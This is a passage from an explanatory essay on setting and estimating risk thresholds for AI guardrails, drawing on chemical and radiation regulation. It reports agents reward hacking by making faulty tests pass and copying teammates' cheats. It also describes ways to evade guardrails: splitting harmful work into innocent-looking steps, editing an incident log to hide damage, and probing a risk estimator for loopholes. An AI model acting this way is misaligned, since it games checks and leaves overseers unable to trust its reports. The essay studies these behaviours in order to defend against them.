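Bengio's group, which proposed the p > c rule, later set separate thresholds for a single answer and for everything the system does. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI that only makes predictions, with a guardrail that can release or withhold each one. The guardrail withholds a prediction if releasing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by at least α. A second threshold, A<sub>safe</sub>, is the largest rise in those log-odds the designer will accept from the whole deployment, compared with a system that never answers.

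The odds of an event with probability p are p ÷ (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Suppose the probability of the harm is 1 in a million if the guardrail withholds a prediction and 2 in a million if the guardrail releases it. Releasing the prediction doubles the odds, so the log-odds rise by ln 2, or about 0.69. The guardrail would withhold this prediction if α were 0.5 and release it if α were 1.

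This measure is a form of marginal risk, since it counts only the harm that the release adds. But it depends on the ratio of the two risks, not their difference. A rise from 1% to just under 2% also counts as 0.69, although it adds about 9,800 times as much probability as the rise from 1 to 2 in a million. An operator with a budget of 10 harms a year therefore can't choose α without knowing the background risk.

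Small rises can add up to a large one. Suppose α is 0.02 and the guardrail releases 1,000 predictions, each of which raises the log-odds by 0.01 and so stays within the limit. If the rises add, the total is 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000 and raises a risk of 1 in a million to about 2%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that meeting α each time does not guarantee meeting A<sub>safe</sub>, and that a designer has to establish how the separate rises combine. If the number of releases is limited, they suggest dividing the total into fixed shares or keeping a running budget. They leave the details to future work, including whether to reset the budget between episodes.

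They also caution that the comparison assumes withholding is the safer choice. This is usually true for predictions, but often not for actions. For example, an agent might have switched off a clinic's old booking system and be about to switch on the new one. Switching it on has a 2% risk of losing appointments, while stopping now has a 5% risk. A guardrail with an absolute cut-off of 1% would block the switch and leave the clinic with the higher risk, whereas one that compared the two risks would allow it.

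Bengio and colleagues recommend giving agents a cautious default action to fall back on when the proposed one looks too risky. In the clinic, this might mean turning the old system back on and calling a member of staff. The eCFR similarly requires rocket operators to design their rules for destroying or stopping a rocket in flight to avoid doing so when it would put the public at greater risk than letting the rocket continue.

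### Actions that depend on one another

Someone who wants to get harmful work past a guardrail can divide it into steps that each look innocent, and an agent can do the same by accident. For example, it might copy a customer list into a project folder and a week later share the folder with a contractor. Either action would be fine alone. A guardrail can rate the second action as high-risk only if it has access to the history from before the current session. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a mental-health chatbot that makes a user more vulnerable over many conversations, while its guardrail wrongly judges each reply safe.

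Copies of one model can also share an error. Suppose an operator uses two guardrails, each of which misses 1% of dangerous actions. If their errors are independent, both will miss about one of the invented service's 10,000 dangerous actions a year. If both use the same language model and misread the same commands, both may miss the same 1%, or 100 actions a year. Aircraft engineers face this problem with backup systems, and the FAA advises them to check whether failures are independent and to look for mistakes in design, manufacturing or maintenance that could disable several systems at once.

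The chatbot example shows how much the assumption of independence can matter. Bengio and colleagues imagine that harming 100 users would require the guardrail to misjudge 100 replies to each of them, and that 1% of possible guardrails would misjudge any given reply. If the errors were independent, the share of guardrails that misjudged all 10,000 replies would be 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. If a single misunderstanding caused every error, it would be 1%. Their theorem doesn't assume independence, but the smaller figure is a valid estimate only if the errors are independent.

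Shared errors make bad years more likely even when the average stays the same. If the invented service averages 10 unrelated harms a year, it will have more than 20 about once in 600 years. If all its harms come from one fault that has a 1% chance each year of causing 1,000 of them, the average is still 10, but the operator is likely to see no harm for decades and then 1,000 harms in one year. HSE uses the term "societal risk" for the relationship between how often an event happens and how many people it affects. Its guidance on chemical sites favours using the expected number of deaths, and reports that research had questioned giving large accidents extra weight. A business that could survive 10 harms a year but not 1,000 at once still has good reason to set a separate limit on the chance of a very bad year.

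### Agents that copy each other

Agents that work in teams can influence one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether cheating spreads between them. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. Its instructions were not to tailor its program to the tests, and to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test expected. In many of the experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' programs, usually with a label showing whether an automatic check had accepted each one.

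Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, 94% of agents cheated after they saw an accepted cheat in the record, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when one line was added to say that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But agents also learned a working method from the cheat, and many copied it even after it was rejected. When an AI reviewer checked the programs, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat also cheated.

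Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Each agent saw its six neighbours' work without labels. On the first problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, the share was only 12% after the third round. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for other agents. This comparison is weaker evidence of cause than the experiments that changed only a label, because agents with cheating neighbours may have differed in other ways. On a second problem, nobody cheated.

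Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted. Cheating on a programming test is much less serious than leaking customer data. Still, anyone who had tested the OpenAI model working alone would have badly underestimated how often it broke the rule in a team.

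The number of dangerous proposals a guardrail faces may therefore depend on its own past decisions. If other agents copied one wrongly allowed action, and the invented service's dangerous proposals rose from 10,000 to 100,000 a year, the guardrail's miss rate would have to fall from 0.1% to 0.01% to stay within the budget. Hiding blocked actions from other agents might help, though Vaid leaves that for future research. Warnings worked best before the automatic check had accepted a cheat, so an operator should also tell the other agents about a dangerous shortcut as early as possible.

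### Chemicals one at a time and in mixtures

Regulators have long had a similar problem with chemicals. Callahan and Sexton describe how US agencies controlled pollution mostly one chemical at a time, although people are exposed to many at once. Some substances are more harmful in combination, such as tobacco smoke and asbestos, which together raise the risk of lung cancer more than either does alone.

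When the EPA has no data on a mixture of chemicals, it normally assumes that their effects add up. One method, the hazard index, divides a person's exposure to each chemical by the amount they could take in for life with reasonable certainty of no harm, then adds the results. Three chemicals, each at 60% of its safe amount, would pass individually, but together they have an index of 1.8, and an index above 1 may call for further study.

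An operator can make the same calculation for different kinds of action. Suppose it limits each customer's yearly risk from payments, deletions and file transfers to 1 in 1,000 each. A customer at 60% of each limit passes all three checks but has a total risk of 1.8 in 1,000. With 10,000 such customers, the operator would expect 18 harms a year, compared with 10 if each customer's total risk were 1 in 1,000.

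Adding up the risks still misses interactions. Callahan and Sexton note that scientists usually don't know whether the sum is too high because the chemicals weaken each other's effects, or too low because they strengthen them. Finding out takes large experiments. Testing three chemicals at five doses each, with six animals per group, requires 750 animals and covers only one sequence of exposures.

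Combinations of software tools are easier to test. An agent with 20 tools has 190 possible pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and an operator can try many of them in a simulation without hurting anyone. A security engineer could probably name some of the worst pairs in advance, such as a tool that reads passwords and one that sends messages outside the company. The guardrail can then apply a much stricter cut-off to outside messages once the agent has read a password.

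## Estimating the probability that an action causes harm

Nobody can directly measure a risk as small as 1 in 10 million. Toxicologists have the same difficulty, so Mantel and Bryan estimated risks at low doses by extending a curve from high doses. The choice of curve can affect the estimate more than the measurements do. Reading a guardrail's score as a tiny probability involves much the same extrapolation. Bengio's group has proposed a more careful method, but has tested it only in a small game.

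### From animal tests to one in a million

A typical animal study gives each dose to about 50 animals. If none of them develops a tumour, the true risk at that dose could still be about 6%, because at that risk a group of 50 would have no tumours about one time in 20. Ruling out a risk above one in a million with the same confidence would take about 3 million animals, and more if some animals develop tumours without the chemical. An unusually large study by William Russell of Oak Ridge National Laboratory used more than 2 million mice to study radiation and inherited mutations, according to an essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

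Most researchers instead give animals doses high enough to cause many tumours. Rodricks notes that the results typically go no lower than a risk of about 1 in 10, which is 100,000 times the FDA's limit. A regulator has to assume how the risk falls from that level to the limit as the dose is reduced.

The simplest assumption is the linear no-threshold model, in which risk falls in proportion to dose and reaches zero only at zero dose:

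risk at a low dose = risk at the tested dose × low dose ÷ tested dose

Mantel and Bryan's method uses the tail of the normal distribution, or bell curve. Each tenfold cut in the dose moves the risk one standard deviation further into the tail. A risk of 1 in 10 lies 1.28 standard deviations from the centre, so a tenth of the dose puts it at 2.28, or about 1 in 89. Later cuts reduce the risk by much more than tenfold because the tail thins out quickly.

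The table applies both methods to a hypothetical chemical that causes tumours in 10% of animals at a daily dose of 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. It leaves out Mantel and Bryan's allowance for chance variation in the results.

| Daily dose (mg per kg) | Risk, linear model | Risk, Mantel–Bryan curve |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 89 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1,900 |
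| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 110,000 |
| 0.0001 | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 6 billion |

At 1 milligram the two predictions are 1.0% and 1.1%, too close to distinguish in any practical experiment. At the lowest dose they differ about 6,000-fold. A regulator with a limit of one in a million would allow 0.0001 milligrams under the linear model and about 0.0034 milligrams, 34 times as much, under Mantel and Bryan's.

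Mantel and Bryan meant their curve to overstate low-dose risks, but Rodricks recalls that later papers showed it did not reliably do so. If the true relationship is linear, their curve is much too low at the bottom of the table. The FDA chose the linear model after reviewing several methods, and the EPA used a related one that the statistician Kenny Crump published in 1976. By then, many competing curves fitted the same data about equally well but gave very different estimates at low doses. Opponents used these differences to attack risk assessment as a whole, so EPA officials were anxious for agencies to adopt consistent methods.

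### Upper bounds and layers of caution

The measured risk is uncertain too. If 5 of 50 animals develop tumours, the best estimate is 10%, but the true risk could plausibly be as high as 20%. Agencies often extrapolate from the upper figure, which here halves the permitted dose. They do this because many limits based on best estimates would be too loose, and leaving people exposed to a carcinogen is usually worse than restricting a product a little too much.

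Combining several cautious assumptions can make a risk estimate much more cautious than intended. Suppose an assessor calculates a risk by multiplying four uncertain factors, such as the chemical's potency in rats and the amount that people breathe, and gives each factor a value with only a 5% chance of being too low. If the factors are independent, equally uncertain and log-normal (a common assumption for quantities that multiply), the final estimate has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being too low. An official who asked for 95% confidence probably wouldn't know that the estimate provides about 99.95%.

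EPA deputy administrator David Fotouhi criticised this stacking of assumptions in *Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments*, an April 27, 2026 memo to agency staff. He was criticising the agency's Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), which has produced toxicity values for chemicals since 1985. His main example is ethylene oxide, a gas that hospitals and manufacturers use to sterilise medical equipment. Critics had complained that the IRIS value was at least 10,000 times lower than the levels that occur naturally in the human body. Fotouhi also cites an EPA proposal which found that the choice of curve and the use of an upper bound had made the value up to five times lower.

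Only the second figure measures the effect of caution. The first does not show that the IRIS value is wrong, because that value estimates the risk that pollution adds to whatever risk the body's own ethylene oxide may cause. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, also reported that Fotouhi had worked as a lawyer for Medline, a company that uses the gas. *Calif. steps up chemical reviews amid EPA program demise* (Borst, 2026) reports that a California agency published its own draft value in May 2026, and that the agency's director called it "very similar" to EPA's 2016 figure. A fivefold overstatement may well be real, but it would be modest for low-dose extrapolation.

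Fotouhi's memo tells each EPA office to make its own assessments, suited to the laws it enforces. In *EPA Moves to Dismantle the IRIS Centralized Chemical Risk Assessment*, the lawyers Targ, Leopold and colleagues (2026) point out that the memo provides no new method or replacement values, and that offices could end up with different standards. EPA officials worried about the same inconsistency in the 1970s.

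An operator can avoid hidden layers of caution by recording a best estimate and a range for each factor, then adding caution once, at the end, where everyone can see how much there is.

### For and against the linear model

The linear model has fairly good support at moderate doses of radiation. Among atomic bomb survivors, the risk of solid cancers (those other than blood cancers) rises in proportion to dose down to about 100 milligray, roughly twice the annual limit for American nuclear workers. Below that, chance variation increasingly hides any effect. About 20% of Americans die of solid cancers. If a low dose raised this to 20.1%, researchers would need two well-matched groups of about 2.5 million people each to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

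Supporters of the model use biological arguments to fill the gap. A threshold could exist only if cells repaired all the relevant damage at low doses, or if a single track of radiation could not start a cancer. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) judged this unlikely in 2012. The body's defences against tumours are efficient but sometimes fail, and the staff saw no reason to think that these defences work differently against tumours caused by radiation.

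Critics answer that cells repair DNA and adapt to low doses, so a straight line drawn from high doses may overstate the risk or predict one where none exists. The Cato Institute essay adds that a National Academy of Sciences panel recommended the linear model in 1956 partly because it believed that genetic damage from radiation was permanent and accumulated. Russell's mouse experiments soon cast doubt on this, because female mice showed no increase in mutations even when they received radiation about 27,000 times faster than from natural sources. A later committee kept the linear model by relying on the male mice. Paul Selby, a former student of Russell's, then found an error in the data on the untreated mice, and the essay calculates that the corrected results would have supported a threshold. It also accuses Hermann Muller, who won a Nobel Prize for work on radiation and mutation, of concealing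 contrary evidence.

Even if the essay is right about the history, it mainly weakens an early argument for the model. Mutations that mice pass to their offspring are only indirect evidence about cancer in people. More recent human data indicate that any threshold would be too low to support the critics' case. A 2020 analysis cited by the NRC concluded that any threshold for cancer would be no higher than 1 rem, while the annual limit for workers is 5 rem.

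The two sides largely agree about risks at doses high enough to study, but disagree about what to assume at lower doses. The NRC treated this as a policy question when it adopted the linear model for its 1991 rules. It said that nobody had firmly established whether very low doses cause cancer, and that it would use the model without convincing evidence for a threshold. A regulator that instead required convincing evidence that very low doses cause cancer could choose differently based on the same studies.

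### What US agencies changed in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider the linear model and the related requirement to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). ALARA requires nuclear plants and hospitals to reduce radiation doses where reasonable, even when the doses are already below the legal limit. In 2021 the NRC had rejected petitions to abandon both.

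In its July 2026 proposal, the NRC kept the linear model because it found no alternative that had scientific consensus and was ready for use in regulation. It also considered fixed thresholds below which cancer risk would count as zero, but concluded that the evidence did not support them. It proposed to drop ALARA, however, arguing that a test of reasonableness had become an expectation that companies would reduce doses in every way available. Companies would instead have to take set precautions as doses rise towards the existing dose limits, which would not change. The NRC expects this to save industry about $9.5 million a year. A summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules*, says that the proposal keeps the linear model but narrows its use.

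The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* objects that the NRC confirmed the science behind the model while removing a protection based on it. That description is fair, but the NRC did not necessarily contradict itself, because a regulator can believe that a tiny dose carries a tiny risk and still decide that removing the risk is not worth the money. It is harder to know whether doses would gradually rise towards the limits once nobody had to keep them lower. *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (McDermott, 2026) reported that the NRC expected to finish the rule within months and that the Energy Department had already stopped using ALARA. *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) reported that in late August the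 NRC was still preparing to abandon the requirement.

EPA has proposed a bigger change for formaldehyde, which manufacturers use in wood products and plastics. EPA's January 2025 evaluation relied on a cancer estimate from IRIS. That December, its *Formaldehyde; Updated Draft Risk Calculation Memorandum* (2025) proposed to drop the estimate and base protection on the concentration in air that causes sensory irritation. EPA still says that enough exposure can cause cancer and that formaldehyde poses an unreasonable risk. But it now argues that preventing irritation would also prevent cancer, so it doesn't need to calculate a cancer risk.

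EPA's scientific advisers had given it some grounds for this. Many members of one committee thought that formaldehyde causes cancer mainly by a route other than direct damage to DNA, and the committee reported that most of the information presented to it supported a threshold. But UCSF PRHE, a health and environment research programme at the University of California, San Francisco, says that the new approach would severely underestimate the risk. ProPublica reports that EPA adopted the linear assumption almost 40 years ago for chemicals that damage DNA, including formaldehyde, to protect people who face many small cancer risks every day. The dispute is therefore partly about how formaldehyde causes cancer, which further experiments could help to settle.

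### What calibration measures

To check whether a guardrail's stated probabilities match how often harm really happens, a tester collects actions whose outcomes people have labelled, groups them by stated probability, and compares each group's average with the share of its actions that proved harmful. Here is an invented test of 10,000 actions:

| Average stated probability | Actions | Harmful | Observed share | Gap (percentage points) |
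|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 8,000 | 240 | 3% | 2 |
| 30% | 1,000 | 400 | 40% | 10 |
| 70% | 600 | 360 | 60% | 10 |
| 95% | 400 | 340 | 85% | 10 |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which weights each gap by the share of actions in the group:

0.80 × 2 + 0.10 × 10 + 0.06 × 10 + 0.04 × 10 = 3.6 percentage points

A guardrail can be well calibrated without being useful. If it gave every action in this test a probability of 13.4%, the overall share of harmful actions, its calibration error would be zero, but its probabilities could not be used to distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones.

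The errors found in guard models are far larger than regulators' limits. Even if the correction in *NEXUS* worked equally well on Qwen3Guard, the model Lek and colleagues tested, it would leave an error of about 2 percentage points, or 20,000 in a million.

### Why a good score says little about one in a million

A guardrail could do very well on such a test and still be badly wrong about rare harms. Suppose it estimates that each of the invented service's 99 million reading and searching actions a year has a 1 in 100 million chance of causing harm. The operator would then expect about one harm a year. If the true risk were 1 in 100,000, there would be about 990. This mistake would add only about 0.001 percentage points to the calibration error, too little for anyone to notice.

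The tester could examine the lowest-risk group separately, but to be 95% confident that its risk is below 1 in a million, they would have to label about 3 million actions from that group and find no harm in any of them. At one minute each, this would take one person about 25 years of full-time work. For a cut-off of 1 in 10 million, it would take about 250 years.

Developers can instead fit a correction to the labelled actions and extend it to the rest. A common method multiplies the log-odds of each score by a constant. A constant of 0.9 changes a score of 10% to about 12% and a score of 90% to about 88%, and a test on a few hundred actions could easily miss differences that small. The same constant changes a score of one in a million to four in a million. The original score could be even further off if the same curve doesn't hold at such low probabilities. Toxicologists can use evidence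 about cells and DNA to argue for a particular curve, but developers know much less about why an agent that is nearly always safe occasionally acts unsafely.

The probability of a rare harm is often easier to estimate by breaking the harm into more common events. Suppose an agent comes across a password in 1 in 1,000 sessions, copies it into a message in 1 in 100 of those, and sends the message outside the company in 1 in 10 of those. The risk of a leak by this route is one in a million per session, though no single step is rarer than 1 in 1,000. A tester can set up a few thousand sessions in which the agent finds a password and measure how often it copies and sends it. These sessions have to resemble real work, because an agent may behave differently when a password looks planted. The calculation covers only the routes that somebody has thought of, so the true risk of a leak is likely to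 be higher.

### Keeping every plausible explanation

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* proposes a guardrail that uses many theories, each a full account of how the world produces data and when harm occurs. The guardrail gives every theory a starting weight, then uses Bayes' rule to raise the weights of theories that fit the data well and lower the others.

The paper compares the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates of harm, it will underestimate the danger whenever the right member is one of the few who are worried. Taking the highest estimate is safer, but then one badly mistaken member could block every action. The guardrail therefore takes the highest estimate among the theories that remain plausible, and blocks the action if that estimate exceeds the cut-off.

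The guardrail ranks theories by weight to decide which are plausible. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. A smaller α keeps more theories, which makes the guardrail more cautious.

Suppose an agent proposes a payment, and the guardrail has three theories. Theory A has a weight of 90% and puts the risk of harm at 0.1%. Theory B has a weight of 9% and puts it at 5%, and theory C has a weight of 1% and puts it at 60%. The weighted average is about 1.1%, so a guardrail that used the average would allow the payment at a cut-off of 2%. The cautious guardrail's decision depends on α:

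| α | Theories kept | Highest estimate | Decision at a 2% cut-off |
|---:|---|---:|---|
| 0.5 | A | 0.1% | Allow |
| 0.05 | A and B | 5% | Block |
| 0.005 | A, B and C | 60% | Block |

The paper's main result states how small α must be for the highest estimate to be a safe upper bound. Let w be the starting weight of the true theory, and let δ be the chance of failure that the operator will accept. If α < δ × w, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every step and for every proposed action:

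P(H | Z, τ<sub>true</sub>, x) ≤ the highest P(H | Z, τ<sub>i</sub>, x) among the theories the guardrail keeps

Here H is harm, Z is everything observed so far, τ<sub>i</sub> is one of the theories, and x is the situation together with the proposed action. In words, the true probability of harm does not exceed the highest plausible estimate.

The proof uses the fact that, when the true theory generates the data, 1 divided by its weight never rises on average. The chance that this value ever grows by a factor of 1 ÷ δ is therefore at most δ. This means the true theory's weight has a probability of at least 1 − δ of never falling below δ × w, which is more than α. Because the weights add up to 1, a theory whose weight is above α always counts as plausible. The guardrail then keeps the true theory, so the highest estimate is at least as high as that theory's.

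This result assumes that the list includes the true theory with a starting weight above zero, and that the guardrail calculates all the weights exactly. It doesn't assume that observations are independent, which is important because an agent's actions affect what it sees later. The paper also has a simpler bound for independent observations, in which the guardrail uses the theory with the largest product of weight and harm probability. The bound holds once there are enough data, but the theorem doesn't specify how much.

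The main bound requires a smaller α as the list of theories grows. With 1,000 theories of equal starting weight and δ at 5%, α must be below 1 in 20,000. But a 5% chance that the bound fails at some point is far too high for an operator worried about one-in-a-million risks. Reducing δ to one in a million would require α below 1 in a billion, and the guardrail would then have to account for some extremely unlikely theories.

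### The exploding bandit

The paper tests these ideas in a game based on a "multi-armed bandit", a row of slot-machine arms with unknown payouts. Each of the 10 arms has 10 yes-or-no features that the agent can see. A hidden list determines which features pay, and an arm's average reward is the number of its features that do. The actual reward varies randomly around this average. If a reward ever exceeds a set level, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The level is roughly the average reward of the best arm, so an agent that pursues high rewards also runs a high risk of explosion.

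An episode lasts up to 25 steps and ends early if the guardrail rejects every arm. There are 1,024 possible hidden lists, and each serves as one theory. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes at various cut-offs with four kinds of guardrail:

| Guardrail | Estimate it compares with the cut-off | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | True probability of harm | Almost no deaths at low cut-offs, many at 10% because risk builds up over 25 steps |
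| Averaging | Weighted average over all theories | No deaths at low cut-offs, frequent deaths at higher ones, and generally less reward than cheating |
| Plausible set | Highest estimate among plausible theories | Few deaths and little reward when α was near 0, frequent deaths when it was near 1 |
| Independent-data version | Estimate from the theory with the largest product of weight and harm probability | About as cautious as the plausible set with a low α |

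With the plausible-set guardrail, raising α let the agent take more risks and earn more reward, but at a 10% cut-off and high α, the agent died so early and often that its reward began to fall. With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action even at the higher cut-offs.

At middling values of α, the more elaborate plausible-set method performed much like simple averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse. But the game probably favours averaging. The researchers drew each hidden list at random with equal probability, and the guardrail started from the same equal weights, so its average was well calibrated by design. Real operators can't be sure their starting weights are right, so extra caution might help them more.

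The researchers also ran an agent that chose arms at random, with no guardrail and no explosions, to check how often the highest plausible estimate was at least as high as the true risk. For larger values of α, this happened much more often than the theorem guarantees. But for actions with a true risk of 50%, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low. The good overall figure came from less dangerous actions, where an underestimate would have mattered less. A tester who reports one average for a guardrail can likewise miss poor performance on the more dangerous actions.

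### Too much caution, and errors in the estimator

The bound prevents the guardrail from underestimating risk but does not limit how much it may overestimate it. The paper lists this first among its open problems. Some theories fit all the data, however much there is, and still predict harm from harmless actions. For example, one theory might be that exporting a customer's records on 29 February will erase them. Exports on other days provide no evidence against it, so if its starting weight is high enough, the guardrail will block exports on that date. The paper suggests that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour to give the guardrail evidence against such theories.

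The game was small enough for the researchers to calculate every weight exactly. In realistic settings, a neural network would have to estimate the weights and quickly find the most worrying plausible theory for each action. Nobody could write out a complete theory of a company's computers and customers, so the guardrail would have to work with partial explanations. It would also need to turn a written rule such as "do not harm customers" into something whose probability it could estimate. The paper suggests research directions for these problems but does not solve them.

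The theorem doesn't cover the errors that any learned estimator will make. If the network misses the most worrying theory, the highest estimate may be far too low. It may also be too high, because taking the highest of many noisy estimates tends to select overestimates. A guardrail could easily block many harmless actions and still let dangerous ones through.

The guardrail may learn about harm from records, such as an incident log. While the log works properly, the theory "harm occurs" and the theory "the log records harm" fit the data equally well, so an agent that could edit the log might appear safe by hiding the damage. The paper partially addresses this problem by making α small enough that both theories will probably stay in the plausible set while the log works properly. If the true theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can then block the first attempt to tamper with the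 log.

The paper also discusses how to stop an agent from learning to find loopholes in the risk estimator. Suppose the estimator wrongly rates 1 in 10,000 versions of a dangerous command as very low risk. An agent that tries 1,000 versions has about a 10% chance of getting one through, if the errors are independent. OpenAI's rule of ending the agent's turn after three denials in a row makes such a search much harder, even when the estimator's true error rate is unknown.

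## Using a safety margin when probabilities cannot be trusted

A regulator that can't reliably estimate a very small risk can still find a dose that does measurable harm and keep people's exposure far below it. European food regulators have used this method, called the margin of exposure, since 2005 for substances that damage DNA. It avoids stating a probability of cancer, although the benchmark they chose implies one. An operator could limit the size of an agent's deletions or payments in much the same way, but this wouldn't work for the many dangerous actions that don't have a size.

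### Why European regulators declined to state a probability

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU on food risks, deals with many substances that are both genotoxic (they damage DNA) and carcinogenic. Some of them form when people fry potatoes or cure meat, so a ban would achieve little. Scientists generally assume that even a small dose can have an effect, and before 2005 the usual advice was to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable". EFSA's *Explanatory Note of the Opinion on a Harmonised Approach* (2005) points out that officials could not use this advice to decide which substance to deal with first, because it was the same however potent the carcinogen was and however much of it people ate. Scientists were also finding more of these substances as detection improved, as had happened under the Delaney clause.

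Estimates of cancer risk would have allowed a ranking, and American agencies were already producing them with the linear no-threshold model. But EFSA pointed out that such estimates depend critically on the choice of model. The UK Committee on Carcinogenicity's *Risk characterisation methods* rejects linear estimates because they look more precise than they are. Another difficulty, according to Boobis (2013), is that anyone who manages a risk by the expected number of cancers must first decide, as a matter of policy, how much risk to accept.

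### How to calculate a margin of exposure

The calculation usually starts with a long animal study. *Risk assessment of small organoarsenic species in food* describes one in which male rats drank water containing an arsenic compound for 104 weeks, at daily doses of 0, 0.63, 2.5 or 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Assessors fit curves to the number of animals with tumours at each dose and use them to estimate the benchmark dose, which causes tumours in 10% of the animals that would otherwise have had none. They use 10% because most animal studies are too small to measure a weaker effect well.

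The choice of curve makes little difference at this level. *Risks for public health related to the presence of furan and methylfurans* reports seven curves fitted to the same liver tumour data, and the highest estimate of the benchmark dose was only 1.9 times the lowest. By contrast, the linear and Mantel–Bryan curves differed about 6,000-fold when extended to a very low dose. The best argument for the method is that it uses the curves only where there are data to check them.

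Assessors then use the lower confidence limit of the benchmark dose instead of the best estimate. The two can differ widely. For the flame retardant TDBPP, *Update of the risk assessment on emerging and novel brominated flame retardants* reports a best estimate of 0.411 milligrams per kilogram a day, based on kidney tumours in male rats, but a lower limit of 0.073. Weak data therefore count against a substance, and a company that thinks its product is safer than the limit implies has a reason to pay for a better study.

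The last step is a division:

margin of exposure = lower confidence limit of the benchmark dose ÷ dose people receive

Schrenk, Bignami and colleagues (2023), in *Risk assessment of N‐nitrosamines in food*, applied this to a family of chemicals found in cured meat, processed fish and beer. One of the most potent, NDEA, causes liver tumours in rats, with a lower limit of 10 micrograms (10,000 nanograms) per kilogram of body weight a day. The data on several of the others were poor, so the assessors treated all ten nitrosamines in the calculation as equally potent. Their highest estimate of exposure was for toddlers at the 95th percentile, meaning that 95% of toddlers take in less. It came to 208.8 nanograms per kilogram a day, which gives

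10,000 ÷ 208.8 ≈ 48

Across all the age groups and diets that Schrenk and colleagues considered, margins for people with high exposure ran from 48 to 3,337. The exposure figures were rough, partly because they had no suitable data on nitrosamines in vegetables, cereals or milk. True exposure could have been three times lower or eight times higher, so the toddlers' margin of 48 could have been about 6 to 144. Even so, they were 98–100% certain that the margin at high exposure was below 10,000 in every age group, and concluded that nitrosamines in food raise a health concern. They were willing to state a probability because the main uncertainty was about what people eat, which they could bound, and not about a curve that nobody can observe.

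### Where 10,000 comes from

EFSA considers a margin of 10,000 or more to be "of low concern", provided that it comes from an animal study of this kind. EFSA's *Margin of Exposure* explains the figure as four factors of 10 multiplied together:

| Factor | What it allows for |
|---:|---|
| 10 | People may be more sensitive than the test animals |
| 10 | Some people are more sensitive than others |
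| 10 | People's cells differ in how well they repair DNA |
| 10 | Other uncertainties, including the fact that the starting dose already causes tumours |

The first two factors make up the traditional safety factor of 100, which regulators use for chemicals that do not cause cancer by damaging DNA. They may multiply it by another 2 to 5 if there are gaps in the data. For sulfites, which are preservatives, EFSA lowered the factor to 80 because it had data on how people's responses differ. Each factor thus accounts for something assessors do not know, and they can reduce it when they have better data.

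The UK committee added a second boundary to make the results easier to explain to the public. It says a margin below 10,000 "may be a concern", one between 10,000 and 1 million is unlikely to be a concern, and one above 1 million is highly unlikely to be.

The UK committee holds that exposure should be as low as reasonably practicable whatever the margin, because any dose may carry some risk. EFSA likewise advises that a margin of 10,000 should not stop officials from reducing exposure further, and that in principle nobody should deliberately add such substances to food. European policy therefore treats deliberate additions much as the Delaney clause does, and uses the margin for contamination that nobody can fully avoid.

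Hougaard Bennekou, Allende and colleagues (2025) standardised the method's terminology in EFSA's *Statement on the use and interpretation of the margin of exposure approach*. They specified that a "concern" means that officials need to act, and left the benchmark of 10,000 in place. EFSA (2025) listed mixtures, exposure from sources other than food, and the choice of starting dose among the questions for a fuller revision. A working group was still revising the guidance in July 2026, and EFSA expects to finish by the end of 2027 (*Scientific Committee 131st Plenary meeting*, EFSA, 2026).

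### The probability hidden in the benchmark

At the starting dose, the extra risk to the animals is about 10%. If risk falls in a straight line to zero, then dividing the dose by 10,000 also divides the risk by 10,000:

10% ÷ 10,000 = 1 in 100,000

The Norwegian Scientific Committee for Food Safety (2005) pointed this out in its comments on EFSA's proposal. It wrote that EFSA could give the impression of having worked out its safety factors afterwards to arrive at this level of risk, "without coming clearly out and saying so". It also thought EFSA had given weak support for the third and fourth factors.

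The Norwegian committee had a point, because someone had to decide that a margin of 10,000 was enough, and that was as much a policy decision as the FDA's choice of one in a million. People also still wanted a probability. Hougaard Bennekou and colleagues report that when EFSA's animal feed panel called an additive "of low concern", officials asked how likely harm was. The panel answered that harm to the animals was "very unlikely", but it was not using the phrase as EFSA's probability scale defines it, so the officials still had no number.

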